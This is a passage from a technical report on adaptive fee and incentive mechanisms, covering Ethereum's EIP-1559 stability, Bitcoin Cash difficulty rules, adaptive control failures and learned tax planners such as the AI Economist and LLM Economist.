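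The number 21 is the elasticity of demand at the resting fee: a fee 1% higher cuts the load by 21%. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems*, give the general condition. With elasticity $\varepsilon$, small deviations die out only if

$$d\,\varepsilon < 2$$

In the example, $d$ must therefore be below 0.095.

*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) analysed the rule before Ethereum adopted it in August 2021. It proved that when demand is twice the target, the fee converges from any starting point if $d$ is below a threshold that depends on how valuations are distributed. For valuations between 200 and 220, the threshold is 0.089. It also proved that the fee always ends up within a fraction $d$ of its resting value, even when it never settles.

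With larger steps the fee may become chaotic, which in the paper's sense means that the system has cycles of every length and that many pairs of paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. A tiny error in measuring today's fee then makes a long forecast worthless. Leonardos and colleagues proved that for any step size, however small, some distribution of valuations produces chaos. An operator therefore can't certify a step size as safe without knowing something about the population's valuations.

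The average block size stays close to the target even when individual block sizes vary chaotically. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that at $d=1/8$ the long-run average is never below the target and at most 6.27% above it. The small excess arises because a full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or about 0.984, so the fee drifts downward unless full blocks slightly outnumber empty ones. An exponential version of the formula, in which the two changes cancel exactly, meets the target on average.

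Theory also supports simple rules on welfare grounds. Angeris, Diamandis and Moallemi (2024), in *Multidimensional Blockchain Fees are (Essentially) Optimal*, compared a simple updating rule, one case of which resembles Ethereum's, with the best constant prices a designer could set knowing the whole future. Over $T$ periods, the average welfare gap between them shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, even under the worst possible user behaviour. Neither result helps an operator whose system fails when a single period overloads it.

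### What the running network shows

*Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) examined the first weeks of live data. In a calm stretch of 450 blocks, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) while blocks swung between empty and full. Over the whole sample, 24% of blocks were more than 95% full.

The same step size was too small when demand surged. When a sale of digital collectibles opened on 14 August 2021, the average price users offered rose from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. A fee that can rise by at most 12.5% per block needs about 30 blocks, or six and a half minutes, to rise that much.

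Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, describe Ethereum as empirically stable. They cite estimates of its elasticity between 9.09 and 16.29, with 12.45 preferred; *Blockchain Price vs. Quantity Controls* (2024) uses a similar figure of 12.6. At 12.45, $d\varepsilon$ is 1.56, so the fee overshoots at every block but the deviation shrinks by 44% each time. At 16.29 it is 2.04, slightly past the limit. If these estimates are right, Ethereum is probably stable but close to the limit.

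The 2021 swings don't refute this, since some had nothing to do with the fee. At the time, blocks arrived at random intervals, about 13 seconds apart on average. Even at exactly the right fee, with willing users arriving at a steady rate, about 15% of intervals would be long enough to make a block more than 95% full. That explains much, but not all, of the observed 24%.

Ethereum later changed how it creates blocks and moved to regular 12-second intervals. Leonardos and colleagues (2022) report that the average overshoot then fell from about 2.9% to 2.0%. Given how the overshoot is calculated, 2.0% implies that a typical block was still more than 50% above or below the target. Such averages can't separate irregular demand from swings that the rule causes. A better test would be whether empty blocks follow full ones more often than chance predicts.

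Elasticity also depends on what users are deciding. The estimates of 9 to 16 are for a place in the next block, and a user who dislikes the current fee can often wait a minute. Ethereum has a separate market for data space, where other networks buy room to post their records. *Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (2026) finds a median elasticity of 0.22 there, so a 10% higher fee cuts purchases by about 2%. With a step size of 1/8, which brings the market for block space close to instability, a deviation in the data market would take about 25 updates to halve.

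### Why similar agents make a given step more dangerous

If users' valuations differ widely, a small rise in the fee drives away a few of them. If the valuations are nearly the same, it drives away almost everyone, and a small cut brings them all back. In the example above, with the resting fee at 210, the elasticity is 420 divided by the width of the range of valuations:

| Valuations | Elasticity | Largest stable $d$ |
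|---|---|---|
| 190 to 230 | 10.5 | 0.19 |
| 200 to 220 | 21 | 0.095 |
| 209 to 211 | 210 | 0.0095 |

Ethereum's step of 1/8 is safe for the first population and more than ten times too large for the last.

Copies of one AI model could easily resemble the last row. Suppose 500 firms run their buying agents on the same model, with similar instructions and the same public data. The agents may value a job slot within 1% of one another, while 500 human buyers would disagree by far more. Reid and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which buying agents all switch to the cheapest seller at once. The claim about copies is inferred from the mathematics, since the fee studies measured human users and conventional bots. Still, an operator who calibrated a step size on a mixed population should test it again when many participants move to the same model.

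Growth in demand has a similar effect. If demand in the example rises from two to ten times the target, the resting fee goes only from 210 to 218, but the elasticity goes from 21 to 109 because many more users are close to the margin. Leonardos and colleagues use this case in their 2021 paper to illustrate chaos at Ethereum's step size. In their simulations, demand also jumped when the network kept pending transactions whose maximum price was below the current fee, because these piled up and became valid together as soon as the fee fell. Discarding them immediately almost eliminated the periods of violent swings.

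### Delay

So far, participants have responded to a new fee immediately. If they respond late, the rule keeps correcting a gap that earlier corrections have already dealt with. For a response that arrives entirely $L$ updates late, Zhou and colleagues give the condition

$$d\,\varepsilon < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2L+1)}\right)$$

| Updates of delay | Limit on $d\varepsilon$ | Largest stable $d$ when $\varepsilon = 21$ |
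|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.007 |

With one block of delay, $d = 0.05$ fails, although it looked perfect in the first table. The marketplace's audit formula is also sensitive to delay. Near the target, half a point of extra auditing cut misreporting by a full point, which is a response of 2. Multiplying that response by a step size of 0.5 gives 1, which is safe if sellers react within the week but right at the limit if they take a week longer.

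Zhou and colleagues studied delay in groups of linked blockchains, where a transfer that starts on one chain uses capacity on another many blocks later. The arriving load reflects the fee when the user decided to make the transfer, which may be out of date. In simulations with an elasticity of 16, the largest safe step fell by up to 84.8%, from 0.125 to 0.019. In the Cosmos group, Cosmos Hub uses a step of 0.125 and Osmosis uses 0.1, both above their simulated limits of 0.056 and 0.019. Neither chain has shown the problem in operation, but demand on both is so weak that their fees rarely leave the minimum, so nobody knows their real elasticity.

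An unstable chain can disrupt the chains connected to it, even if they use cautious step sizes. In one set of simulations, a single unstable chain filled as much as 49.5% of the blocks on connected chains whose step sizes were within the safe range. Linked agent marketplaces could face the same problem if agents in one routinely commission work in another.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues add a term to the fee formula that compares the current fee with the fee when the arriving users made their decisions. If the fee has risen since then, the term holds back further increases, because the higher fee has yet to affect those arrivals. This stabilised the simulated chains without needing an accurate estimate of elasticity.

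### Bitcoin Cash in 2017

An update rule can also fail because it moves faster in one direction than the other. Bitcoin's computers, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward. The network adjusts the puzzle's difficulty every 2,016 blocks, about two weeks, to keep blocks ten minutes apart. Bitcoin Cash kept this rule when it split from Bitcoin in August 2017, but it risked losing most of its miners, and the puzzle would then have been far too hard for those who remained. Its developers therefore added an emergency adjustment that cut the difficulty by 20% whenever six blocks had taken more than twelve hours.

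The emergency rule could only lower the difficulty, so raising it again had to wait for the regular adjustment. Miners could use the same machines for either currency, and *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (2019) describes how they exploited this. They left Bitcoin Cash while it was hard to mine and returned in large numbers once the emergency cuts made it easy. Blocks then arrived much too fast until the regular adjustment raised the difficulty, and the miners left again. Bitcoin Cash's chain ended up thousands of blocks ahead of Bitcoin's, which meant its mining reward would halve sooner.

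On 13 November 2017 Bitcoin Cash replaced both rules with one that adjusts the difficulty up or down at every block, based on the previous 144 blocks (about a day). The rule also limits each adjustment to between half and double (*A Jumping Mining Attack and Solution*, 2020). This ended the worst swings, but Ilie, Werner and colleagues found in *Unstable Throughput* (2020) that the new rule still produced cycles in block times through positive feedback. A burst of fast blocks shifts a plain average twice, once when it enters the window and again a day later when it leaves, although nothing new has happened. Ilie and colleagues proposed exponential weights, which fade gradually like those of a forgetting factor, and these removed the severe oscillations in their simulations.

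No averaging scheme removes miners' incentive to switch. Miners who all compare the same two profit figures are about as similar as participants can be. *Using Economic Risk to Model Miner Hash Rate Allocation in Cryptocurrencies* (2018) simulated sudden changes in the currency's price under the 144-block rule and found that large changes disrupted block times for a day or more.

### How adaptive controllers fail

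Rules that estimate before they act can fail in further ways, which control engineers discovered over several decades. Around 1960, some of them used the MIT rule, which moves a parameter in whichever direction reduces the squared error. Its effective step grows with the size of the signals, so a setting that worked for small commands could make the system unstable with large ones. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) explains this failure, several later ones, and the remedies for them.

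One of them arises when the parameter stays constant for a long time, because an estimator can learn how participants respond to a change only if the parameter changes. Suppose that misreporting has reached its target and the operator leaves the audit rate alone for a year. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, old observations lose weight and no new information replaces them, so $P$, the measure of uncertainty, grows about 240-fold. Now the audit rate rises by a tenth of a point, and in the same week misreporting happens to rise by 0.3 points. The formula gives this coincidence so much weight that the estimated response goes from −0.94 to −0.17. The next time misreporting is a point too high, the rule raises the audit rate by 5.8 points when 1.1 would have been enough. If the chance rise had been 0.4 points, the estimate would have become positive, and the rule would have cut audits whenever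 misreporting went up.

The wild moves that follow provide the information needed to correct the estimate. The system then calms down, and the drift begins again. Engineers call these episodes bursting. To an operator, a burst would look like a crisis with no apparent cause after months of stable operation.

Charles Rohrs and colleagues published the most famous counterexample in 1985. They took controllers that others had proved stable for a simple system and applied them to one that also had small, fast lags that the model left out. A slight but persistent disturbance made the controllers' settings drift until the lags destabilised the loop. The result showed that a proof of stability applies to the model and may not hold if the real system has a small delay that the model omits. In a marketplace, such a delay might be the few days that a firm takes to update its agents' instructions. The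 work did not disqualify adaptive control altogether, though Anderson describes it as an attempt to do so.

Anderson also stresses that a fitted model is valid only for a limited range of controllers. An estimate from audit rates between 10% and 14% is little guide to what sellers would do at 40%, so a rule that jumps to 40% based on the model is extrapolating beyond the data. One response is multiple-model control, in which designers prepare several models with a controller for each, and the system switches to whichever model currently predicts best.

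### Remedies and their costs

The first remedy is a smaller step, sized for the strongest plausible response and the longest plausible delay. If the step is half the reciprocal of the expected elasticity and there is no delay, the loop stays stable until participants respond four times as strongly as expected. With a delay of one update, that limit falls to twice as strongly.

A step can also be too small to do anything. Moonbeam, a chain in the Polkadot group, uses a step of 0.004. Zhou and colleagues found that the correlation between the base fee and the price users paid was 0.004 in the busiest tenth of Moonbeam's blocks, compared with 0.974 on Ethereum. Users were competing through tips, in the kind of auction the base fee was supposed to replace.

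Some designs use more than one speed. According to Berger and colleagues, Robinhood Chain adds up two backlogs to set its fee. In settings close to its recent ones, the first backlog has a high target and a fast response. At twice that target, the fee grows by a factor of 2.7 in 12 seconds, which protects the computers from overload. The second has a target six times lower, and at twice that target the fee takes a day to grow by the same factor, which limits how much data the network accumulates over months.

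Reijsbergen and colleagues made the step size $d$ variable. Their rule uses the average fullness of the last eight blocks. If it is below 25% or above 75%, the fee is evidently far from where it should be, and $d$ increases by 0.025; otherwise $d$ shrinks by 5%. Alternating full and empty blocks average out near 50%, so oscillation makes the step smaller, while a real surge in demand makes it larger. In simulations based on the 2021 data, the share of nearly full blocks fell from 23% to 5%. However, the simulated users didn't act strategically, and a fee that can move faster may also be easier for participants to manipulate.

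Averaging the signal reduces noise but adds delay, as it did in SWARM's circuit breaker. If the rule uses the plain average of the last $N$ readings, small deviations die out only when

$$d\,\varepsilon < N\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi}{N}\right)$$

The limit on the step size is 2 for one reading and 0.49 for an average of ten. An operator who tries to calm an unstable rule by switching to a ten-period average without reducing the step size may make the swings worse.

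Bounds limit the damage from a bad estimate or a faulty signal. Bitcoin's difficulty can change by at most a factor of four per adjustment, and fees on Arbitrum and Robinhood Chain can rise by at most 20% a second. A bound doesn't make an unstable rule stable. In the worked example, blocks still alternated between full and empty even though the fee stayed within a narrow band.

A rule with a zone of no change ignores gaps that are probably noise. If the marketplace audits 400 jobs a week and the true misreporting rate is 2%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 0.7 points, so the operator might leave the audit rate alone unless the gap exceeds 1.4 points. However, a real rise from 2% to 3% can then persist indefinitely. A rule that estimates responses should also stop discounting old data while the parameter is not changing, or the loss of that data during quiet weeks will lead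 to the next burst.

The last remedy is to vary the parameter slightly on purpose, so that the data always contain some variation to learn from. The marketplace could audit a random half of its sellers at 12.5% and the rest at 13.5%. Both groups face the same market each week, so a surge in demand or a new kind of job affects them equally, which avoids the error that gave Arbitrum's fees the wrong sign. This method is slow. With 400 audits a week in each group, the operator would need about 16 weeks to measure the response to within roughly a quarter of a point of misreporting per point of auditing. Sellers in the stricter group may also object, and agents that learn which group they are in could adjust their behaviour before the experiment ends.

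## When the regulator and the agents both learn

The update rules so far treat the strength of the participants' response as a fixed property of the population, which the rule either allows for or estimates. AI agents may be less predictable, because many of them learn. They try strategies and shift towards those that earn more, so the same fee can produce different behaviour in March and in June. A planner is a trained model, so it learns too, from what the agents do.

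Researchers describe this as a two-level problem. Let $r$ stand for the rule's parameters, $\theta_i$ for agent $i$'s strategy, $U_i$ for its payoff and $W$ for social welfare. The planner wants

$$\max_r\; W\big(\hat\theta(r)\big), \qquad \hat\theta_i(r) = \arg\max_{\theta_i}\, U_i\big(\theta_i, \hat\theta_{-i};\, r\big)$$

The planner looks for the parameters that give the best outcome once every agent has found its best strategy under them. To solve this exactly, it would have to wait after each change until the agents had finished learning. That is usually too slow even in a simulation, so the planner and agents learn at the same time, and each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve.

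### Looking one step ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, studied the problem in games small enough to work out by hand. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets nothing. If the players cooperate with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the first player's expected payoff simplifies to

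$$U_1 = 1 - x + 3y$$

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Total welfare is $W = 2 + 2x + 2y$, which is highest when both cooperate, but each player does better by defecting.

A planner now pays a subsidy $s$ for each cooperative move. This simplifies their planner, a small neural network that sets a separate reward or punishment for each outcome. The subsidy is a transfer and does not count as welfare. If the planner takes behaviour as given and calculates how $W$ changes with $s$, it gets zero, because $s$ does not appear in the formula for $W$. If it also counts the cost of the payments, it cuts the subsidy to zero, because in its calculation the payments have a cost and no benefit.

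Baumann and colleagues' planner instead predicts the players' next learning step. Each player's cooperation probability is $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the player moves $\theta$ in whichever direction raises its own payoff, subsidy included:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(s-1)\,x(1-x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the player's step size. If both players start from the same $x$, welfare after their updates is approximately

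$$W + 4\alpha\,(s-1)\,[x(1-x)]^2$$

This does depend on $s$. At the experiment's starting values, $x = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, each extra unit of subsidy adds 0.0014 to next-step welfare. The effect is tiny but always positive, even when the subsidy is below 1 and the players are still learning to defect, because a larger subsidy slows that learning.

The formula also shows that such a planner will struggle if it is introduced after the players have learned not to cooperate, because it then has very little to learn from. If they cooperate only 1% of the time, the same calculation gives a figure about 360 times smaller.

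In the experiments, the planner and players learned together for 4,000 episodes. Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off and let the players continue for another 4,000. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation.

| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken (mutual defection is worst for both) | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
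| Stag Hunt (cooperating pays best if the other does too) | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing the rare defection cost less, and actual payments fell towards zero. An operator could then remove the incentives in Stag Hunt, where cooperation sustains itself, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation depends on the threat of punishment. Low payments alone therefore don't show that the incentives are no longer needed.

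These results depend on how much the planner knows. The planner spent 0.77 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it knew the players' expected payoffs exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, cooperation dropped to 61.3% and spending rose to 3.31. The method also uses the players' internal parameters. A planner could infer these from the players' moves, but Baumann and colleagues point out that agents may have a reason to hide how they work.

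### Learning through the agents' updates

Larger games have no simple payoff formula to differentiate. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the look-ahead idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward.

One of their test games, Escape Room, shows why an ordinary learning planner fails. An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if some of the others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The planner can give any agent an extra reward of up to 2. Suppose it offers 1.10 for pulling the lever. The agents change their strategies only after the episode ends, so the planner's reward for that episode doesn't show whether the offer was good. An ordinary planner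 can succeed only if it happens to repeat the offer after the agents have responded to it. In eight runs, such a planner succeeded once, with the same random seed that Yang and colleagues had used to tune it.

Their remedy changes the order of events. The agents play under the current incentives, update their strategies, and play again. The planner then judges the incentives by the second round and traces the result back through the agents' updates:

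$$\nabla_r W = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta_i}{\partial r}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial W}{\partial \hat\theta_i}$$

The first factor is how much agent $i$'s updated strategy depends on the incentives, and the second is how much welfare depends on that strategy. The full version also subtracts the cost of the incentives. This is a meta-gradient, a gradient taken through another learner's update. With five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the best possible result is about 26, which is 30 for three escapes, minus 2 for the effort and just over 2 for the payments. The meta-gradient planner reached this optimum, and it also reached the optimum of about 40 with ten agents.

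A regulator that looks one step ahead can still miss effects that take longer to appear. In one simulated economy, a planner set taxes to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. It found early on that heavy taxes on skilled agents made incomes almost equal before anyone had time to work less. Measured welfare peaked after about 1,300 episodes. Then the agents adjusted and productivity collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900. The planner recovered by changing its taxes, but in a real economy people would have lived through the slump.

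The method also requires the agents' strategies and gradients, or good imitations of them. A marketplace operator has neither when the agents belong to other firms.

### The AI Economist

Salesforce Research developed the best-known learned planner between 2020 and 2022. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated world in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Agents differ in skill, so some earn far more per house. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is split equally among all agents.

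Training the agents and the tax-setting planner at once was unstable. High random taxes early on led agents to learn that work was never worthwhile, and they stopped exploring. The designers therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100%. They also rewarded the planner for varying its choices, so that agents experienced many taxes before the planner settled on any.

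The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best marginal tax rate at income $z$ in a simpler, one-period economy:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e}$$

$G$ is the weight that society puts on extra money for people earning above $z$, $a$ describes how incomes are distributed around $z$, and $e$ is the elasticity of income, or how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep. In the 2020 experiments, the planner scored 16% higher than the formula on equality multiplied by productivity.

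A revised version by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) reported smaller gains. With four agents, the planner outperformed the formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on a welfare measure that favours the poor. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. Part of the drop may come from a stronger baseline, because the 2020 version estimated the formula's elasticity by regression, while the revised version used whichever elasticity worked best.

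The choice of elasticity matters. In the four-agent world, regression estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of around 3. If $G$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 22%, while 3 gives 8%. Much of the mismatch comes from trade between agents. When the tax on high incomes rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, so the gatherers who sell them earn less, even though the higher rate never applies to them. The formula assumes that each agent responds to taxes independently of the others. In a one-step economy where that assumption holds, the planner and the formula produced nearly the same taxes.

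The agents also learned to avoid tax. The planner's schedule had its highest rates in the middle brackets, and skilled agents responded by alternating between high-income and low-income years. For example, if the rate is 60% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 20% on the rest, an agent that earns 160 coins every year pays 80 a year, or 160 over two years. An agent that earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next pays 112, which is 30% less on the same total income. Nobody programmed this behaviour, and it did not appear under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. The planner still outperformed the formula.

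In 2020 the team tested whether these gains carry over to people by trying one learned schedule on participants recruited online, who played a simplified game for money. It did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity and better than every alternative on welfare weighted towards the poor. But the schedule stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment did not test a planner that keeps learning from people.

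Yang and colleagues rebuilt the AI Economist on a smaller map, and their copy never outperformed the fixed US federal tax rates, even with staged training. Their own meta-gradient planner beat those rates when every agent learned from scratch, but with staged training, welfare dropped abruptly in one of its four runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's ranking depends on the measure of welfare chosen and on agents being limited to the modelled actions. The simulated agents cannot emigrate or hide income, whereas sellers in a marketplace can leave or open a second account.

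### Language models on both levels

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the specially trained networks with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model played 100 workers, each with a biography and a skill level drawn from US census data, who chose how many hours to work. It also played the planner, which read a summary of past results and proposed changing the tax rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The model was not retrained, and all learning came from the prompts, which included a record of what had worked.

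In the detailed results for seven brackets, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the US schedule, while a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. The abstract nevertheless claims an improvement on Saez's approach. The comparison somewhat favours the Saez-style schedule, because Karten and colleagues found it by searching around the planner's own solution. Still, the planner, a modest language model, came fairly close without any formula for how workers respond.

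The planner's performance depended on its prompt. It reached 84.9% of the best achievable welfare when the prompt included one sentence encouraging it to explore and another telling it to settle on what worked. Without the second sentence, it reached 63.0%.

Their most useful result for an operator concerns the length of the tax year, that is, how long the workers had to adapt before the planner changed the rates again:

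| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Share of best achievable welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

Workers took about 120 steps to finish adjusting to new rates, which fits the plateau at 128. The runs with short years were also much shorter overall, so we cannot fully separate the effect of time to adapt from that of total experience using the table. But every run had between 23 and 47 tax years, so the planners with short years did not lack chances to revise. They were probably responding to behaviour that had not yet settled.

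### How fast the planner may move

Theory supports giving agents time. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, analysed a rule that moves each agent's charge towards the harm it does to others. If $x$ is what the agents do and $p$ the charges, then at step $k$ the two change by

$$\Delta x = \gamma_k\,[\,f(x, p) - x\,], \qquad \Delta p = \beta_k\,[\,e(x) - p\,]$$

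Here $f$ is whatever learning method the agents use, and $e$ is the gap between what a little more activity costs everyone in total and what it costs the agent doing it. If one more job costs its seller 2 and the whole marketplace 5, the charge moves towards 3. Wherever this process settles, the agents' selfish choices are also best for the group.

It is certain to come to rest only under several conditions. Each set of charges must lead to exactly one equilibrium, the agents must reach it if the charges stay put, and the charges must be stable once the agents keep up with them. The speed condition is that

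$$\frac{\beta_k}{\gamma_k} \to 0$$

so the charges must move ever more slowly relative to the agents. Step sizes of $\gamma_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k = k^{-0.9}$ qualify. By the 100th update the step for charges is a quarter of the agents' step, and by the 10,000th it is about 6%.

An operator can set $\beta$ but not $\gamma$. If the firms behind the agents start retraining them monthly instead of weekly, a pace of rule changes that was safe becomes too fast, even though the operator changed nothing. The theorem also assumes that both step sizes shrink to zero, which suits a population whose behaviour eventually stops changing. A marketplace that keeps attracting new agents needs step sizes that do not shrink to zero, and the proof does not cover that case.

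Maheshwari and colleagues also warn that a planner that follows the slope of welfare, as the look-ahead planners do, can stop at a bad setting. If a road toll is so high that nobody uses the road, lowering it slightly changes nothing, so the slope is zero and the planner leaves the toll where it is. In their example with two roads, nearly all the points where a slope-following rule could stop were inefficient. Charging agents for the harm they cause avoids this problem, provided the operator can measure the harm.

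Many operators would do something simpler: fit a model to the latest data, set the parameter that the model recommends, and fit again once new data arrive. Performative prediction is the study of this loop, in which using a model changes the data it describes. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that repeated refitting settles if the population is not too sensitive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the condition as

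$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The symbols have new meanings here. Sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data shift when the parameter moves by one unit. Curvature $\gamma$ is how sharply the loss rises as the parameter moves away from its best value, and smoothness $\beta$ is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Curvature is essential because refitting may fail to settle if the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, however insensitive the population is.

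Settling is not the same as doing well, as a small example shows. Suppose the marketplace offers sellers a voluntary checking service with $\theta$ checkers, used by $z$ hundred sellers. The service is worth $\theta z$ and costs $\theta^2/2$. An operator who takes the current number of users as given gets the highest net value by setting $\theta = z$. But more checkers mean shorter waits and therefore more users, so that $z = \varepsilon\theta$. Curvature and smoothness are both 1, and the theorem says that refitting settles if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Starting with 10 checkers:

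| Sensitivity $\varepsilon$ | Checkers after each refit | Net value after each refit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10, 4, 1.6, … | −10, −1.6, −0.3, … | Closes a service that was not worth its cost |
| 0.7 | 10, 7, 4.9, … | 20, 9.8, 4.8, … | Closes a service that was worth its cost |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, … | 70, 101, 145, … | Never settles; grows until the budget runs out |

In the middle row, each refit is correct on the latest data but makes the marketplace worse off. The operator sees demand fall, cuts staff to match, and so causes the next fall. A planner that looked ahead would notice that hiring a checker brings in users. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) showed the result behind this example, that refitting can converge to the worst available point when sensitivity lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. Low sensitivity limits the damage, because the distance from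 the point where refitting settles to the true optimum is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) showed that fitting to the last two rounds instead of only the latest slightly widens the range of sensitivities for which its proof guarantees convergence. With more than five rounds, the guaranteed range is narrower than with one.

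The relative speed at which the regulator and the agents adapt also determines which of them is in effect the leader. In game theory, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. A regulator that changes its rule once a year while agents adapt daily is the leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) showed that the roles reverse when the regulator updates much faster than the agents, because the regulator is then responding to their slowly changing behaviour. For example, a marketplace that updates its fee formula hourly would be the follower if its sellers revised their agents every quarter.

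In the paper's examples, which use simple linear and logistic models, both the regulator and the agents sometimes had lower losses when the agents led. The analysis assumes that agents adapt at a fixed pace, so it does not cover agents who choose their pace based on how they expect the regulator to respond.

### A governor for networks of agents

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, cited earlier for its median detection delay of 71 steps, reports the largest recent experiment on governing learning agents. Its system logs what agents do, looks for shifts in their behaviour with a detector that adapts its own threshold, and works out which agents are most responsible. It then intervenes by changing agents' rewards or directly editing their strategies ("patching"). The figures here are from the paper's second version; the first, published in 2025, reported larger gains.

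The agents were small networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they played one of two games. In one they requested shares of a limited resource, and in the other they contributed to a common pot. Taking close to the maximum, or contributing too little, counted as a violation. The experimenter varied the number of agents, the penalties, how much agents could observe, and the fraction of agents that turned hostile after step 200 of 2,000. Nine methods were tested on each of the 324 resulting combinations, with ten random seeds and three repetitions, for a total of 87,480 runs.

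Governed agents committed fewer violations than ungoverned agents in 96% of the combinations. The median reduction was 11.9%, and the median gain in welfare was only 0.4%. When a tenth of the agents were hostile, the agent ranked as most responsible was almost always one of them.

A breakdown by component changes the picture. These are the results for ten agents sharing a resource, none of them hostile:

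| Method | Share of violations | Welfare | Inequality of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0.520 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Changed rewards only | 0.520 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Patching only | 0.411 | 12.92 | 0.203 |
| Full system | 0.411 | 12.92 | 0.203 |
| Fixed limit on requests | 0.000 | 13.00 | 0.161 |

Changing the rewards had no measurable effect, and all of the improvement came from patching. An operator can patch the agents it runs, but it can't rewrite the strategy of a customer's agent. The second row is therefore the relevant one for a marketplace of independent firms.

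The last row of the table shows a simple fixed rule that cuts back any excessive request before it takes effect. This makes violations impossible, and the rule also produced the highest welfare and the lowest inequality in the table. It works only where the system can recognise a forbidden action in advance and block it. Where the system can do that, the experiment gives no reason to prefer an adaptive rule.

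The benefit also shrank as the network grew. With 500 agents, the system reduced violations by 1.5% when no agents were hostile and by 4.1% when 5% were hostile. With 50 agents, it made shares of the resource less equal, raising the inequality index from 0.141 to 0.156.

### What the agents do not know

In all of these experiments, the learning agents are naive about the planner. Baumann and colleagues' players follow the gradient of their current payoff, and Yang and colleagues' agents do the same with larger networks. The meta-gradient method relies on this because the planner must predict how each agent's next update depends on the incentives, and an agent that deliberately updated its behaviour in some other way would make that prediction wrong.

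In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner rewards cooperation while it is rare and stops once it is common. A player that understood this would have a reason to cooperate just often enough to keep the rewards coming. The simulated players could not discover this strategy, because their learning rule does not account for how their current moves affect the planner's next update.

The AI Economist comes closest to testing whether agents learn to influence a planner that responds to them. Its agents maximised their payoff over ten tax years, and the planner set each year's rates after observing the economy, so an agent could in principle have learned to influence next year's rates. Zheng and colleagues describe a simpler kind of gaming, in which agents moved income between years to suit the rates they expected. A language-model agent could read in the marketplace's terms, or hear from its owner,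 that its behaviour trains the planner, so it would not need millions of rounds to discover this. Karten and colleagues used language models as workers, but prompted them to find the hours of work that suited them under the current taxes.

A direct test would run the same population twice, including the planner's update rule in the agents' instructions only once. Both runs would score the agents over several planner updates instead of one. If welfare under the planner fell sharply when the agents knew the rule, results from agents that didn't know it would be weak evidence of how the planner would perform in a real marketplace.

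Another gap is how much experience planners need. Baumann and colleagues' planner learned over 4,000 episodes, which would take 77 years at one episode a week. The language-model planner needed about 47 tax years. If each tax year were a month, that would take roughly four years, which is still a long time to experiment on paying customers. An operator would therefore have to train most planners on simulated agents, which depend on someone's guess about how real agents learn.

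## How participants feed the regulator false signals

A participant that knows the update rule can deliberately influence the planner, which the learning agents in those experiments did not try to do. It accepts a temporary loss to distort the signal and move the parameter, then profits until the parameter moves back.

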